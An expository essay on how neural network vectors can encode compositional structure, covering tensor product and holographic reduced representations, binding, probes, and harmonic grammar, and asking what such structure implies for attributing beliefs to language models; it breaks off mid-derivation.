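# Compositional structure in neural network representations and the attribution of beliefs

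## What does it mean for a representation to have parts?

A representation is anything that stands for something else, such as a sentence, a map, a thought or a pattern of activity in a brain. It has compositional structure when it consists of reusable parts and its content depends both on the parts and on their arrangement. For example, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words but describe different events. Linguists, logicians and early AI researchers modelled language and reasoning as operations on arrangements of symbols. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, which contain only vectors, or lists of numbers. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s over how a list of numbers could have parts in the relevant sense. The question now matters outside cognitive science too, because people who want to know what a language model represents, or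 whether it believes anything, have only its behaviour and those numbers as evidence.

### The binding problem

The simplest way to make a vector for a sentence is to give each word a vector and add them up. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a small example: if "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" gets [2.6, 1.5]. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this sum. On this view a network encodes each concept as a direction in the space of possible vectors, and encodes several concepts together by adding them. The hypothesis has done well as an account of which concepts a network represents. Addition, however, takes no account of order:

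$$e(\text{cats}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{dogs}) = e(\text{dogs}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{cats})$$

Both sentences get the same vector, so the vector alone doesn't determine who chased whom. The same is true of 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and of "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

The sum does not record which elements go together. The elements of a structure are its fillers, and the positions they occupy are its roles. In "cats chase dogs", for example, the filler "cats" has the role of subject. Binding joins a filler to its role so that the pair stays distinct from other pairings, and the binding problem is how a network can do this. The problem also arises outside language. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) give the example of a network that represents only the features red, green, apple and pear, and so cannot distinguish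 a red apple and a green pear from a green apple and a red pear. They trace a simple form of the problem in neural networks back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961.

### Constituents, productivity and systematicity

The parts that matter for compositional structure are constituents, the pieces that the rules of a language combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) uses the sentence "book thieves steal". One rule joins "book" and "thieves" into a noun phrase, and another joins that phrase to "steal", so "book thieves" is a constituent of the sentence. Words can be adjacent without forming a constituent. "The book fell" is a constituent of "the boy believed the book fell", but not of "the boy who put the note in the book fell", where it was the boy who fell. The same words in the same order can also have different structures. "Big dogs and cats" means one thing if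 "big" applies only to "dogs" and another if it applies to "dogs and cats". According to the principle of compositionality, which most work in semantics presupposes, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning.

Something can represent without having constituents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a hypothetical organism with one internal state that has the function of indicating P and another that has the function of indicating P-and-Q. The two states have nothing in common inside the organism, and neither is part of the other. Pictures are a more debatable case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn claimed in 2015 that pictures have parts but no constituents. The Open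 Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* helps show why someone might think so: in a picture of a red dog, the same part shows both the redness and the shape, so there is no separate piece for "red" that could be reused in a picture of a cat.

People usually give two reasons for thinking that thoughts and other mental representations have parts: productivity and systematicity. Productivity is the ability to think or understand indefinitely many things, including new ones, such as that elephants despise bowling or that 245 + 382 = 627. Systematicity means that anyone who can think or understand "John loves Mary" can also think or understand "Mary loves John". We would expect both abilities if thoughts consist of parts that a thinker can recombine, but they would need some other explanation if every thought were a new and unstructured state. In *Connectionism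 and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) made a well-known argument from systematicity against neural networks as models of the mind.

This is an inference to the best explanation, and it has weaknesses. People who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" do not obviously understand "within a watch", so it is unclear how far systematicity extends even in English. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's compositionality entry also points out that language models handle novel sentences and recombinations of old ones. If they do so without any compositional processing, these two abilities are weaker evidence for compositional structure than they seemed, in people as well as in machines. Good performance alone therefore does not show that a network's representations have constituents.

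A representation can have compositional structure without resembling a sentence. A map that shows a river north of a mountain has parts that a mapmaker could rearrange to show the mountain north of the river. So the absence of anything like English inside a network would not show that its representations lack compositional structure.

### Local and distributed coding

A neural network consists of units, each holding one number at a time, and weighted connections through which the units affect one another. Under local coding, one unit stands for one item. Under distributed coding, a pattern of activity over many units stands for an item, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many different items. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) argues for distributed coding, partly because it generalises automatically. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas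 are similar, then changing the connections to record that chimpanzees like onions also raises the network's estimate that gorillas do. If each species has its own unit, some additional process has to apply to gorillas what was learned about chimpanzees.

Binding makes this harder, as Hinton and colleagues show with dots on a plane. Suppose one group of units encodes horizontal position and another encodes vertical position. A single dot switches on one unit in each group, which together identify its position. But two dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) switch on the same four units as two dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁).

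Using separate units for horizontal and vertical position can fail even with one dot at a time, if the network has to act on the combination. Suppose an output unit should fire for (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) but not for the crossed pairs (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁), and that it fires when the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold θ. Let a₁ and a₂ be the weights from the two horizontal units, and b₁ and b₂ the weights from the two vertical units. The first two pairs require a₁ + b₁ > θ and a₂ + b₂ > θ, so a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ > 2θ. No choice of weights can also satisfy the crossed pairs, because they require a₁ + b₂ ≤ θ and a₂ + b₁ ≤ θ, which makes the same sum at most 2θ.

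One remedy is to give every combination its own unit, but this requires far more units. Telling apart 100 positions on each of two axes takes 200 units if each axis has a separate group, and 10,000 if each combination has its own unit. With six such dimensions, the figures are 600 and a trillion. For sentences, the remedy would mean having one concept for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object. Adding up the vectors would then work, since "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would no longer share their parts. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to do this, because it requires an independent representation of every word in every position. It would also lose much of what made constituents attractive, because nothing learned about cats-as-subject would carry over to cats-as-object.

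Hinton and colleagues also describe an arrangement that needs fewer resources, with a separate group of units for each role. The pattern for chimpanzees goes in the "agent" group and the pattern for onions in the "patient" group, and each group can hold a pattern for any item. The roles have fixed locations, while each item is still distributed across the units in a group. Tensor product representations extend this idea by making each role a vector instead of a fixed group of units.

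Current research on distributed coding mostly uses the term "superposition". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines superposition by feature directions that overlap and by how well a decoder can recover the features from them. Overlap is a different problem from binding, although Greff and colleagues call their fruit example a "superposition catastrophe". A decoder could recover red, green, apple and pear without error and still not reveal which fruit was red.

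### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions in the text to the vector at each position, and another operation transforms each vector separately. The model then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

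An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one position for a given input. A model with 48 layers therefore computes 144 activations for a three-token sentence. Activations change with every input. Training sets the weights, which determine how each layer turns its input into its output, and they stay fixed while the model is in use.

A transformer has information about word order and keeps a separate vector for each position, so it does not simply add up the words of a sentence. But the binding problem returns when the vector at one position combines information about several words. By the time the model has processed "dogs" in "cats chase dogs", attention may have brought information about "cats" and "chase" into the activation at that position. If the continuation depends on who did the chasing, something in the activations has to mark "cats" as the chaser,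 and a list of the concepts in the vector would leave that out.

### Probes and causal interventions

One way to find out what an activation contains is to train a probe on it. A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum with a threshold, that predicts some feature from another model's activations. To look for grammatical subjects, a researcher would run many sentences through the language model, save the activations from one layer, label each with the subject of its sentence, and fit the probe to the labels. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, the activations carry information about the subject.

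A probe can find information in an activation that the model does not use. Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers, both equal to 1 when the subject is "cats" and 0 when it is "dogs", and the next layer multiplies the first number by 5 and the second by 0. A probe on the second number would identify the subject correctly every time, but nothing the network does afterwards depends on that number. A powerful probe may also work out the subject itself. If an activation contained only the words and their order, a good enough probe could learn to identify the subject even if the network never did.

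A causal intervention addresses this directly. The researcher states a hypothesis about how the activation encodes something, changes the activation accordingly, and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. In the invented layer, changing the second number would not change the output. McCoy and colleagues report a real case with a language model that had processed "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". They edited its representation to move "clever" from subject adjective to object adjective, and the model continued as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy because the hypothesis predicted the specific effect. A cruder edit that merely disrupted the output would prove little, since it might have damaged many things at once.

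### Content and attitude

Beliefs, desires, hopes and fears are propositional attitudes, mental states that consist of an attitude and a proposition it is directed at. Reports of them have the form "S A that P". In "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life", hoping is the attitude, and the proposition that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life is the content. Someone else might doubt or fear the same proposition. Belief and desire differ in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes as direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, and is false if it does not. A desire is satisfied if the world comes to match it, but a person with an unsatisfied desire has not thereby made a mistake.

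*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing both the propositions it represents and its attitudes toward them. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough to identify the proposition, since a system in which "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Compositional structure bears on this first problem. But a system that represents the outbreak of a war might believe the war has happened, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument, and the proposition could have the same constituents in the same arrangement each time. Decoding a complete proposition from an activation would therefore still leave open which attitude the system takes toward it.

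Attitudes also differ in whether they are active. Chalmers gives the example of his belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he has even when he is asleep. This belief is dispositional, meaning that it is stored and ready for use. It becomes occurrent when he is actively thinking it. He suggests that in a neural network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. This fits Hinton and colleagues' account of how such networks store patterns. On their account, an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere in the network, but the connection strengths allow the network to re-create it. Each connection helps to store many patterns, so no memory has its own particular location.

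The mapping is a little rough for transformers. If a prompt mentions early on that a meeting is on Tuesday, the activations at those positions remain available to attention while the model processes unrelated text, so the information is stored outside the weights. The mapping is still a useful guide to where to look. Probes and interventions on activations mainly give evidence about what is active during a particular input. Supporting a claim about what a model believes in general also requires evidence about its weights or its behaviour over many inputs.

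Whether anyone could establish such a claim by looking inside a network depends on a series of questions. Can a vector have compositional structure at all? If so, do the vectors in trained networks, including language models, have it, and do the networks use it? If they do, what can we infer from that about what a model believes?

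## How can one vector hold a structured whole?

A tensor product representation (TPR) encodes a structure as a sum of vectors, one for each filler-role pair. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) developed the method in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against neural networks. The paper shows that a single vector can encode a structure's elements and their arrangement, and that a network can recover them. Deeply nested structures need very large vectors, however, and several later schemes accept errors to keep the vectors small.

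### Encoding a structure

The first step is to describe the structure as a set of filler-role pairs. For the string "aba", the roles could be first, second and third position, which gives the pairs a/first, b/second and a/third. Because the roles already record the order, a sum, which ignores order, is enough to combine the pairs.

There is usually more than one way to choose the roles. Instead of numbering the positions, we could give each letter the role "between x and y", where x and y are its neighbours. Smolensky points out that roles like this suit tasks such as forming English past tenses, where the correct ending depends on the neighbouring sounds. But different strings can produce the same set of letter-role pairs. Both "aaa" and "aaaa" have an a after the start of the string, an a between two other a's, and an a before the end, so no choice of vectors could distinguish them.

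The second step is to choose a vector for each filler and each role. The third is to bind each filler to its role with the tensor product, which for two vectors is also known as the outer product. If f has m numbers and r has n numbers, then f ⊗ r is a grid with m rows and n columns, and the entry in row i and column j is fᵢ × rⱼ. The last step is to add up the grids:

$$T = \sum_k f_k \otimes r_k$$

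Writing the rows of T one after another gives a vector of mn numbers. A network can compute these numbers with mn units, each multiplying the activity of one filler unit by that of one role unit.

Take "cats chase dogs" again, and leave out the verb to keep the numbers small. Let cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). Then "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\text{cats}\otimes\text{subject}+\text{dogs}\otimes\text{object}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

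and "dogs chase cats" becomes

$$\text{dogs}\otimes\text{subject}+\text{cats}\otimes\text{object}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The plain sum of the word vectors is (1, 1) for both sentences, but the two TPRs differ.

### Recovering the fillers

The two grids differ, but a network that has to act on the sentence also needs a way to find out which word is the subject. This is called unbinding, and it uses the dot product of two vectors, which multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. For each role rᵢ, we look for a dual vector uᵢ whose dot product is 1 with rᵢ and 0 with every other role vector. Multiplying T by uᵢ then recovers the filler of that role.

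The proof that this is exact takes two lines. If the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, they form a basis of the space they span, and every basis has such dual vectors. Since multiplying f ⊗ r by a vector u gives f scaled by the number r · u,

$$T u_i = \sum_k (f_k \otimes r_k)\,u_i = \sum_k f_k\,(r_k \cdot u_i) = f_i$$

because every term except the i-th is zero.

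In the example, the dual of subject is (1, −1) and the dual of object is (0, 1). Applied to "cats chase dogs", they give

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix}=\text{cats},\qquad \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}=\text{dogs}$$

The same two vectors, applied to the grid for "dogs chase cats", correctly give (0, 1) for the subject and (1, 0) for the object. The duals depend only on the roles, so a network can use them for any sentence, including one with a new filler.

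Unbinding can also recover a role from its filler. Because cats and dogs are (1, 0) and (0, 1) here, each row of the grid is the role of one word. The top row, for cats, is (1, 0), or subject, in the first sentence and (1, 1), or object, in the second. If a word occurs twice, its row is the sum of its two roles.

If object had been (0, 1), each column of the grid would have contained the filler of one role. Hinton and colleagues described this arrangement, with a separate group of units for each role, and Smolensky shows that it is a special case of a TPR. With object = (1, 1), the first column of "cats chase dogs" is the sum of cats and dogs, so no group of units belongs to the subject alone, but the fillers can still be recovered exactly.

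Overlapping roles have an advantage as well. The dot product of two filler-role pairs is the product of the dot products of their parts:

$$(f_1 \otimes r_1)\cdot(f_2 \otimes r_2) = (f_1\cdot f_2)\,(r_1\cdot r_2)$$

If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar vectors, then chimpanzees-as-subject and gorillas-as-subject do too. If the subject and object vectors overlap, then cats-as-subject and cats-as-object overlap too. The cosine, which is the dot product after rescaling both vectors to length one, is 0.71 for each pair in the example. A weighted sum that responds to cats-as-subject will therefore respond somewhat to cats-as-object.

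### Interference and saturation

Exact unbinding needs the dual vectors. A simpler procedure is to multiply T by the role vector itself, which works if the role vectors are orthogonal, meaning that their dot products with one another are zero. Otherwise other fillers leak into the answer. In "cats chase dogs", multiplying by subject gives (1, 1), an equal mixture of cats and dogs, and multiplying by object gives (1, 2), which is dogs with half as much cats mixed in. In general, when we ask for the filler of role i, the filler of role j intrudes with the relative weight

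$$\frac{r_j \cdot r_i}{r_i \cdot r_i}$$

The dual vectors remove this interference, and Smolensky describes a simple learning rule by which a network can find them. But they recover fillers inaccurately if the roles are almost linearly dependent and the activations contain noise. If the object role were (1, 0.1), the duals would be (1, −10) and (0, 10), so an error of 0.01 in the second column of the grid would become an error of 0.1 in the recovered filler.

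A space of N dimensions has room for at most N linearly independent vectors. A TPR with more roles than that has no exact unbinding, but it doesn't suddenly stop working. Smolensky considers role vectors of length one that point in random directions. The expected size of the intrusion from one role into another is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi (N-1)}}$$

With N = 100 this is 0.08, and the sum can hold about 13 pairs before the expected total intrusion is as large as the correct filler. With N = 10,000 the figures are 0.008 and about 126 pairs. By this measure, capacity grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. As Smolensky notes, the estimate is conservative because it adds up the sizes of all the intrusions, whereas positive and negative errors partly cancel in practice.

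He calls this behaviour graceful saturation. A network with separate groups of units for n roles has no units left for the filler of another role, whereas a TPR with overlapping roles can still include it, though this slightly increases interference with everything else in the sum.

Adding TPRs can cause a different confusion even if the roles are independent. The TPR of "cats chase dogs" plus the TPR of "lions chase mice" equals the TPR of "cats chase mice" plus the TPR of "lions chase dogs". Both totals contain cats and lions as subjects and dogs and mice as objects. The sum therefore doesn't determine which subject goes with which object, which is the binding problem again at the level of whole sentences. One remedy is to bind each sentence to a further role, such as "first sentence" or "second sentence", before adding.

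### Trees and the cost of depth

Binding a whole structure to a role is also how TPRs represent trees. A tree for "cats chase dogs" has "cats" on the left and the verb phrase "chase dogs" on the right, and the verb phrase in turn has "chase" on the left and "dogs" on the right. Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, builds such trees from just two role vectors, r₀ for "left child" and r₁ for "right child". The verb phrase is chase ⊗ r₀ + dogs ⊗ r₁. Using it as the filler of r₁ in the sentence gives

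$$\text{cats}\otimes r_0 + (\text{chase}\otimes r_0 + \text{dogs}\otimes r_1)\otimes r_1 = \text{cats}\otimes r_0 + \text{chase}\otimes r_0\otimes r_1 + \text{dogs}\otimes r_1\otimes r_1$$

The role of "chase" is now r₀ ⊗ r₁, meaning "left child of the right child". It differs from r₁ ⊗ r₀, "right child of the left child", because the tensor product depends on order. The term for "cats", at depth 1, has fewer entries than either term at depth 2, so the full vector has a separate block for each depth.

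A fixed matrix can extract the left or right part of any such tree, and another pair of matrices can assemble a tree from two parts. Applying several matrices in sequence is equivalent to applying one, so a network can carry out a fixed series of these operations in a single step. For example, it can swap the two halves of a tree by multiplying the whole vector by one matrix, without producing either half separately. This matters in the dispute over whether the parts of a TPR are real constituents.

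The cost is that every level of depth multiplies the size of the vector by the dimension of the role vectors. With fillers of m dimensions and roles of two dimensions, the block for depth d has m × 2ᵈ numbers. Fillers of 10 dimensions need

$$10 \times 2^5 = 320$$

numbers at depth 5, or 630 if we include the blocks for the shallower levels. At depth 20, the deepest block alone has more than 10 million. Larger role vectors make this much worse: with 10 dimensions for roles as well as fillers, the block for depth 5 already has a million numbers. According to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calculated in 2001 that five levels of embedding would take on the order of 10 million nodes, and judged this "not impossible but not terribly plausible either". Smolensky had himself written in 1990 that the growth could be prohibitive.

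With two-dimensional roles, the 320 numbers correspond to the 32 possible positions at depth 5 of a binary tree, with a filler of 10 numbers for each. So the TPR takes no more room than a list with a separate slot for every position. But nearly all the slots are empty in any one tree. *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024) gives the example of "some sad sheep", whose three words occupy three of the 31 positions in a tree of depth 4.

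### Why no single number needs to mean anything

The grids so far have been small enough to read by eye. We would not expect the activations of a trained network to look like that, even if they had exactly the same structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a more general form, the linearly transformed TPR:

$$E = W\Big(\sum_k f_k \otimes r_k\Big) + b$$

Here the TPR is written as a single list of numbers, W is a matrix that multiplies it, and b is a vector added to the result. W can rotate and stretch the space and change its number of dimensions, and b shifts every vector by the same amount.

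Take strings of two letters, and let A, B and C have the one-number vectors 1, 2 and 3. If the roles for first and second position are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then CA is (3, 1), and anyone who knows the code can read off the letters. Now let

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}2&-1\\1&3\end{bmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{bmatrix}-4\\0.5\end{bmatrix}$$

| String | Plain TPR | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1, 1) | (−3, 4.5) |
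| BA | (2, 1) | (−1, 5.5) |
| AB | (1, 2) | (−4, 7.5) |
| BB | (2, 2) | (−2, 8.5) |
| CA | (3, 1) | (1, 6.5) |

Changing either letter changes both numbers in the right-hand column, so neither number represents a single letter. But replacing A with B in first position always adds (2, 1), whatever the second letter is, and replacing A with B in second position always adds (−1, 3). Subtracting b and multiplying by the inverse of W restores the plain TPR exactly. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications and additions, so they can easily undo such a transformation or work directly with its result.

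A vector can have compositional structure even if it looks like a meaningless list of numbers. The structure is in how the vector changes when the parts change, so we can only see it by comparing the vectors of many inputs. Examining units one at a time would miss it. This is also why tests on trained networks fit W and b along with the filler and role vectors.

W can make the vector smaller, which helps because deeper structures need larger vectors, but it can also destroy information. If W maps 320 numbers to 100, many different grids map to the same vector. That does no harm if the structures a network actually encounters still map to different vectors, but the proof of exact unbinding no longer applies. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can be highly accurate in practice even when the roles are not independent.

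### Keeping the vector the same size

The best-known alternative to the tensor product starts from a fixed limit on size. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, binds two vectors of n numbers into another vector of n numbers, where the tensor product would give n². He uses an operation called circular convolution:

$$(f \circledast r)_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} f_k\, r_{j-k}$$

where the index j − k wraps around to stay between 0 and n − 1. The result is a compressed tensor product. It contains the sums along the diagonals of the grid f ⊗ r, with each diagonal continuing on the opposite side when it reaches an edge.

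The grid for "cats chase dogs" has the entries 1 and 1 on one diagonal and 0 and 1 on the other, so it shrinks to (2, 1). The grid for "dogs chase cats" shrinks to (1, 2), so two numbers are enough to tell these sentences apart. But the grid for "cats chase cats" has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), and it also shrinks to (2, 1). After compression, it can no longer be distinguished from "cats chase dogs", although the original grids were different.

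Plate makes such collisions unlikely by using long random vectors, usually with hundreds or thousands of entries. The n entries of each vector are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/n, which gives the vector an expected length of one. To recover a filler, we convolve the whole with a copy of the role vector in which the first entry stays in place and the others appear in reverse order. The result is the filler plus noise.

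The recovered vector is very noisy. Plate's formulas imply that even with only one encoded pair, the noise in each entry is about as large as the entry itself, and the cosine between the recovered vector and the true filler is about 0.71. With three pairs, the cosine falls to about 0.5. That is still far above chance, because two unrelated random vectors of 512 numbers usually have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. A second component, the clean-up memory, stores the vectors of all known items and returns the one closest to the recovered vector.

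One vector of 512 numbers can hold several pairs of 512-number vectors because the clean-up memory stores the items themselves. The combined vector only needs enough information to identify the items, not to reconstruct them. Choosing one item out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so three pairs, or six items, take slightly less than 60 bits, which Plate says 512 numbers can store comfortably.

What this buys is nesting at no cost in size. Plate encodes "Mark ate the fish" as

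$$\text{eat} + \text{agent}\circledast\text{mark} + \text{object}\circledast\text{fish}$$

This vector has as many dimensions as the vector for "mark", so it can fill another role directly, as in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". Plate points out that with tensor products, the size grows exponentially with depth. Here the size stays fixed, but the noise grows with depth. To find out who ate, one can combine the roles and extract the eater in one step, which is fast but noisy. It is more accurate to extract the eating event first, clean it up, and then extract its agent, but this works only if the clean-up memory already contains the event.

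Circular convolution also ignores order. The combined role "agent of the object" has the same vector as "object of the agent", so a smaller binding problem remains. Plate mostly avoids it by giving each verb its own agent and object vectors, but roles can still be confused when a verb occurs inside a clause governed by the same verb. He also mentions variants of the operation that depend on order.

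The randomness requirement may be the more serious limitation. Vectors learned from data usually have regularities, which are often what makes them useful. *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics* (2013) rejects Plate's scheme for word vectors learned from text, because such vectors are unlikely to meet its conditions. Plate suggests adding another memory that translates unsuitable vectors into suitable ones. This is reasonable in an engineered system, but it makes the scheme a less natural description of vectors that emerged from training.

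Plate's method belongs to a family called vector symbolic architectures or hyperdimensional computing. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) also includes TPRs in this family. All these systems have one operation for binding and another, usually addition, for combining the bound pairs. Most of the others use vectors of one fixed length, typically 1,000 numbers or more according to *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing* (2025). Some also shuffle the entries of a vector in a fixed way to mark its position in a sequence.

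Binding operations differ between systems. According to *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017), systems with binary vectors bind by "exclusive or", which compares two vectors entry by entry and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Applying the same role vector again undoes this exactly, so unbinding a single pair adds no noise. Errors appear once the vector combines several pairs, because unbinding one of them turns the rest into noise.

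A fixed-length vector whose entries have finite precision can take only finitely many values, so no scheme can combine the fixed size of Plate's vectors with the exactness of TPRs for every possible tree. Either the vector must grow with the structure or the scheme must accept some errors, which can be very rare if the structures stay small. Qiu (2023), in *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing*, concludes that among representations that bind and then add, the tensor product is the most compressed one with error-free unbinding. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* proposes a fixed-size scheme that it describes as exact, but collisions between stored items still limit the depth of its structures.

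Dhanraj (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, combined a fixed-size scheme with a language model. He trained an encoder that turns the model's activation into a vector with separate roles for the type of an arithmetic problem and for the ones, tens and hundreds digits of each number. An ordinary algorithm unbinds these fillers and computes the answer, and a decoder adds the result back into the model's activation. Dhanraj reports that this system solved 15.4 times as many problems as prompting the model to reason step by step or using a form of further training that takes little compute. The encoder's success shows that the digits could be recovered from the activations, but the model may not have bound them in this way itself, since the encoder's training imposed the roles.

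It can be hard to tell which of these schemes best describes a network that wasn't designed to use any of them. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) compared three binding operations as descriptions of networks trained on sequences of digits. With filler and role vectors of 20 numbers, the tensor product worked well, while circular convolution and entry-by-entry multiplication did not. But the tensor product of two such vectors has 400 numbers, and the other two operations return only 20. With vectors of 60 numbers, entry-by-entry multiplication did roughly as well as the tensor product. Circular convolution succeeded when the roles were positions counted from the right, but failed when they combined positions from both ends, even though those roles described the network equally well. A close fit by a TPR is therefore better evidence that a network binds fillers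 to roles than that it uses a tensor product to do so.

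## How can a network of numbers follow a grammar?

A TPR can encode an ungrammatical sentence as easily as a grammatical one. "Dogs barks" has a vector, and unbinding recovers its subject and verb exactly. A network that follows a grammar therefore also needs connections that favour the vectors of well-formed sentences. Harmonic grammar is a theory of how connections could do this. In this theory, each activation pattern has a score for how well it fits the network's weights. If the pattern is a TPR, the score is a sum of penalties and rewards for particular constituents and pairs of constituents, which we can read as the weighted rules of a grammar. The mathematics applies most clearly to networks that settle gradually into a stable pattern, and nobody appears to have shown that today's language models work this way.

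### Why settling raises harmony

Take a network with symmetric weights, meaning that the connection from unit i to unit j has the same weight as the one from j to i, and suppose that no unit connects to itself. The harmony of an activation pattern a is

$$H(a)=\tfrac12\,a^{\top}Wa=\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,a_i a_j$$

Two active units raise the harmony if the connection between them is positive and lower it if the connection is negative. Physicists use the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it energy.

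In a settling network, the units keep adjusting to one another until nothing changes. Suppose each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and they update one at a time. Unit i adds up its weighted inputs,

$$n_i=\sum_j w_{ij}a_j$$

and switches on if the total is positive or off if it is negative. The terms of H that involve unit i add up to aᵢnᵢ, so a change in that unit changes the harmony by

$$\Delta H=\Delta a_i\, n_i$$

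A unit only switches on when nᵢ is positive and only switches off when nᵢ is negative, so this product is positive either way, and every change raises the harmony. Since there are finitely many patterns, the network has to stop eventually. This argument fails without symmetric weights, because if one unit excites another that inhibits it in return, the two can keep switching each other on and off.

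The network can stop at a pattern that doesn't have the highest possible harmony. For example, three units with weights w₁₂ = 2, w₂₃ = 1 and w₁₃ = −3 have a harmony of 0 when they are all on. Unit 1 receives 2 − 3 = −1 and unit 3 receives 1 − 3 = −2, so either one will switch off if it updates now. If unit 3 updates first, the network stops at (1, 1, 0) with a harmony of 2, but if unit 1 updates first, it stops at (0, 1, 1) with a harmony of 1. The second pattern is a local maximum because switching any single unit would lower its harmony.

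The usual remedy is to add randomness, so that the network sometimes moves to a pattern with lower harmony and can escape. With the right kind of randomness, the network visits each pattern with a probability proportional to

$$e^{H(a)/T}$$

where T, the temperature, controls how random the changes are. At T = 1, the better pattern in the example is about 2.7 times as probable as the local maximum, and at T = 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as probable. Smolensky gives a version of this result for networks with continuous activations. The network starts at a high temperature and cools down, and it reliably ends at the global maximum only if the cooling is slow enough.

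### From connections to soft rules

Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky (1990), in *Harmonic Grammar*, worked out what harmony amounts to when the activation pattern is a TPR. Write the pattern as a sum of constituent vectors, s = c₁ + c₂ + …, where each c is the tensor product of a filler and a role. Then

$$H(s)=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_\alpha c_\alpha\Big)^{\!\top}W\Big(\sum_\beta c_\beta\Big)=\sum_\alpha \underbrace{\tfrac12\,c_\alpha^{\top}Wc_\alpha}_{H_\alpha}+\sum_{\alpha<\beta}\underbrace{c_\alpha^{\top}Wc_\beta}_{H_{\alpha\beta}}$$

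The left-hand side is about units and connections. The right-hand side has one number for each constituent and one for each pair, and it no longer mentions units at all. There are no terms for three constituents at a time because harmony multiplies activations only two at a time. (The 1990 paper leaves out the ½, which doubles every score and changes nothing else.)

Subject-verb agreement is a small example. The fillers are singular = (1, 0) and plural = (0, 1), and the roles are subject = (1, 0) and verb = (1, 1). These vectors represented cats, dogs, subject and object in the earlier example. The network has four units and two connections, one between units 1 and 4 and one between units 2 and 3, each with a weight of −2.

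| Sentence | TPR | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| dog barks | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| dogs bark | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 0 |
| dogs barks | (1, 1, 1, 0) | −2 |
| dog bark | (1, 0, 1, 1) | −2 |

The network has a rule that harmony falls by 2 if the subject and the verb differ in number, but no unit represents only the subject. Unit 1 is active for a singular subject and also for a singular verb. The rule comes from how the two connections act on whole patterns. In a larger network, thousands of connections could contribute to one rule.

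Legendre and colleagues call this a soft rule. Violating it lowers a structure's well-formedness by a fixed amount, whereas violating a hard rule makes the structure ill-formed.

We can also go in the other direction and choose the rules first. If the constituent vectors are linearly independent, they have dual vectors u, just as role vectors do. Let G be a symmetric table that contains the desired value for each pair of constituents and, on its diagonal, twice the desired value for each single constituent, to make up for the ½ in H<sub>α</sub>. Then the weights

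$$W=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}G_{\alpha\beta}\,u_\alpha u_\beta^{\top}$$

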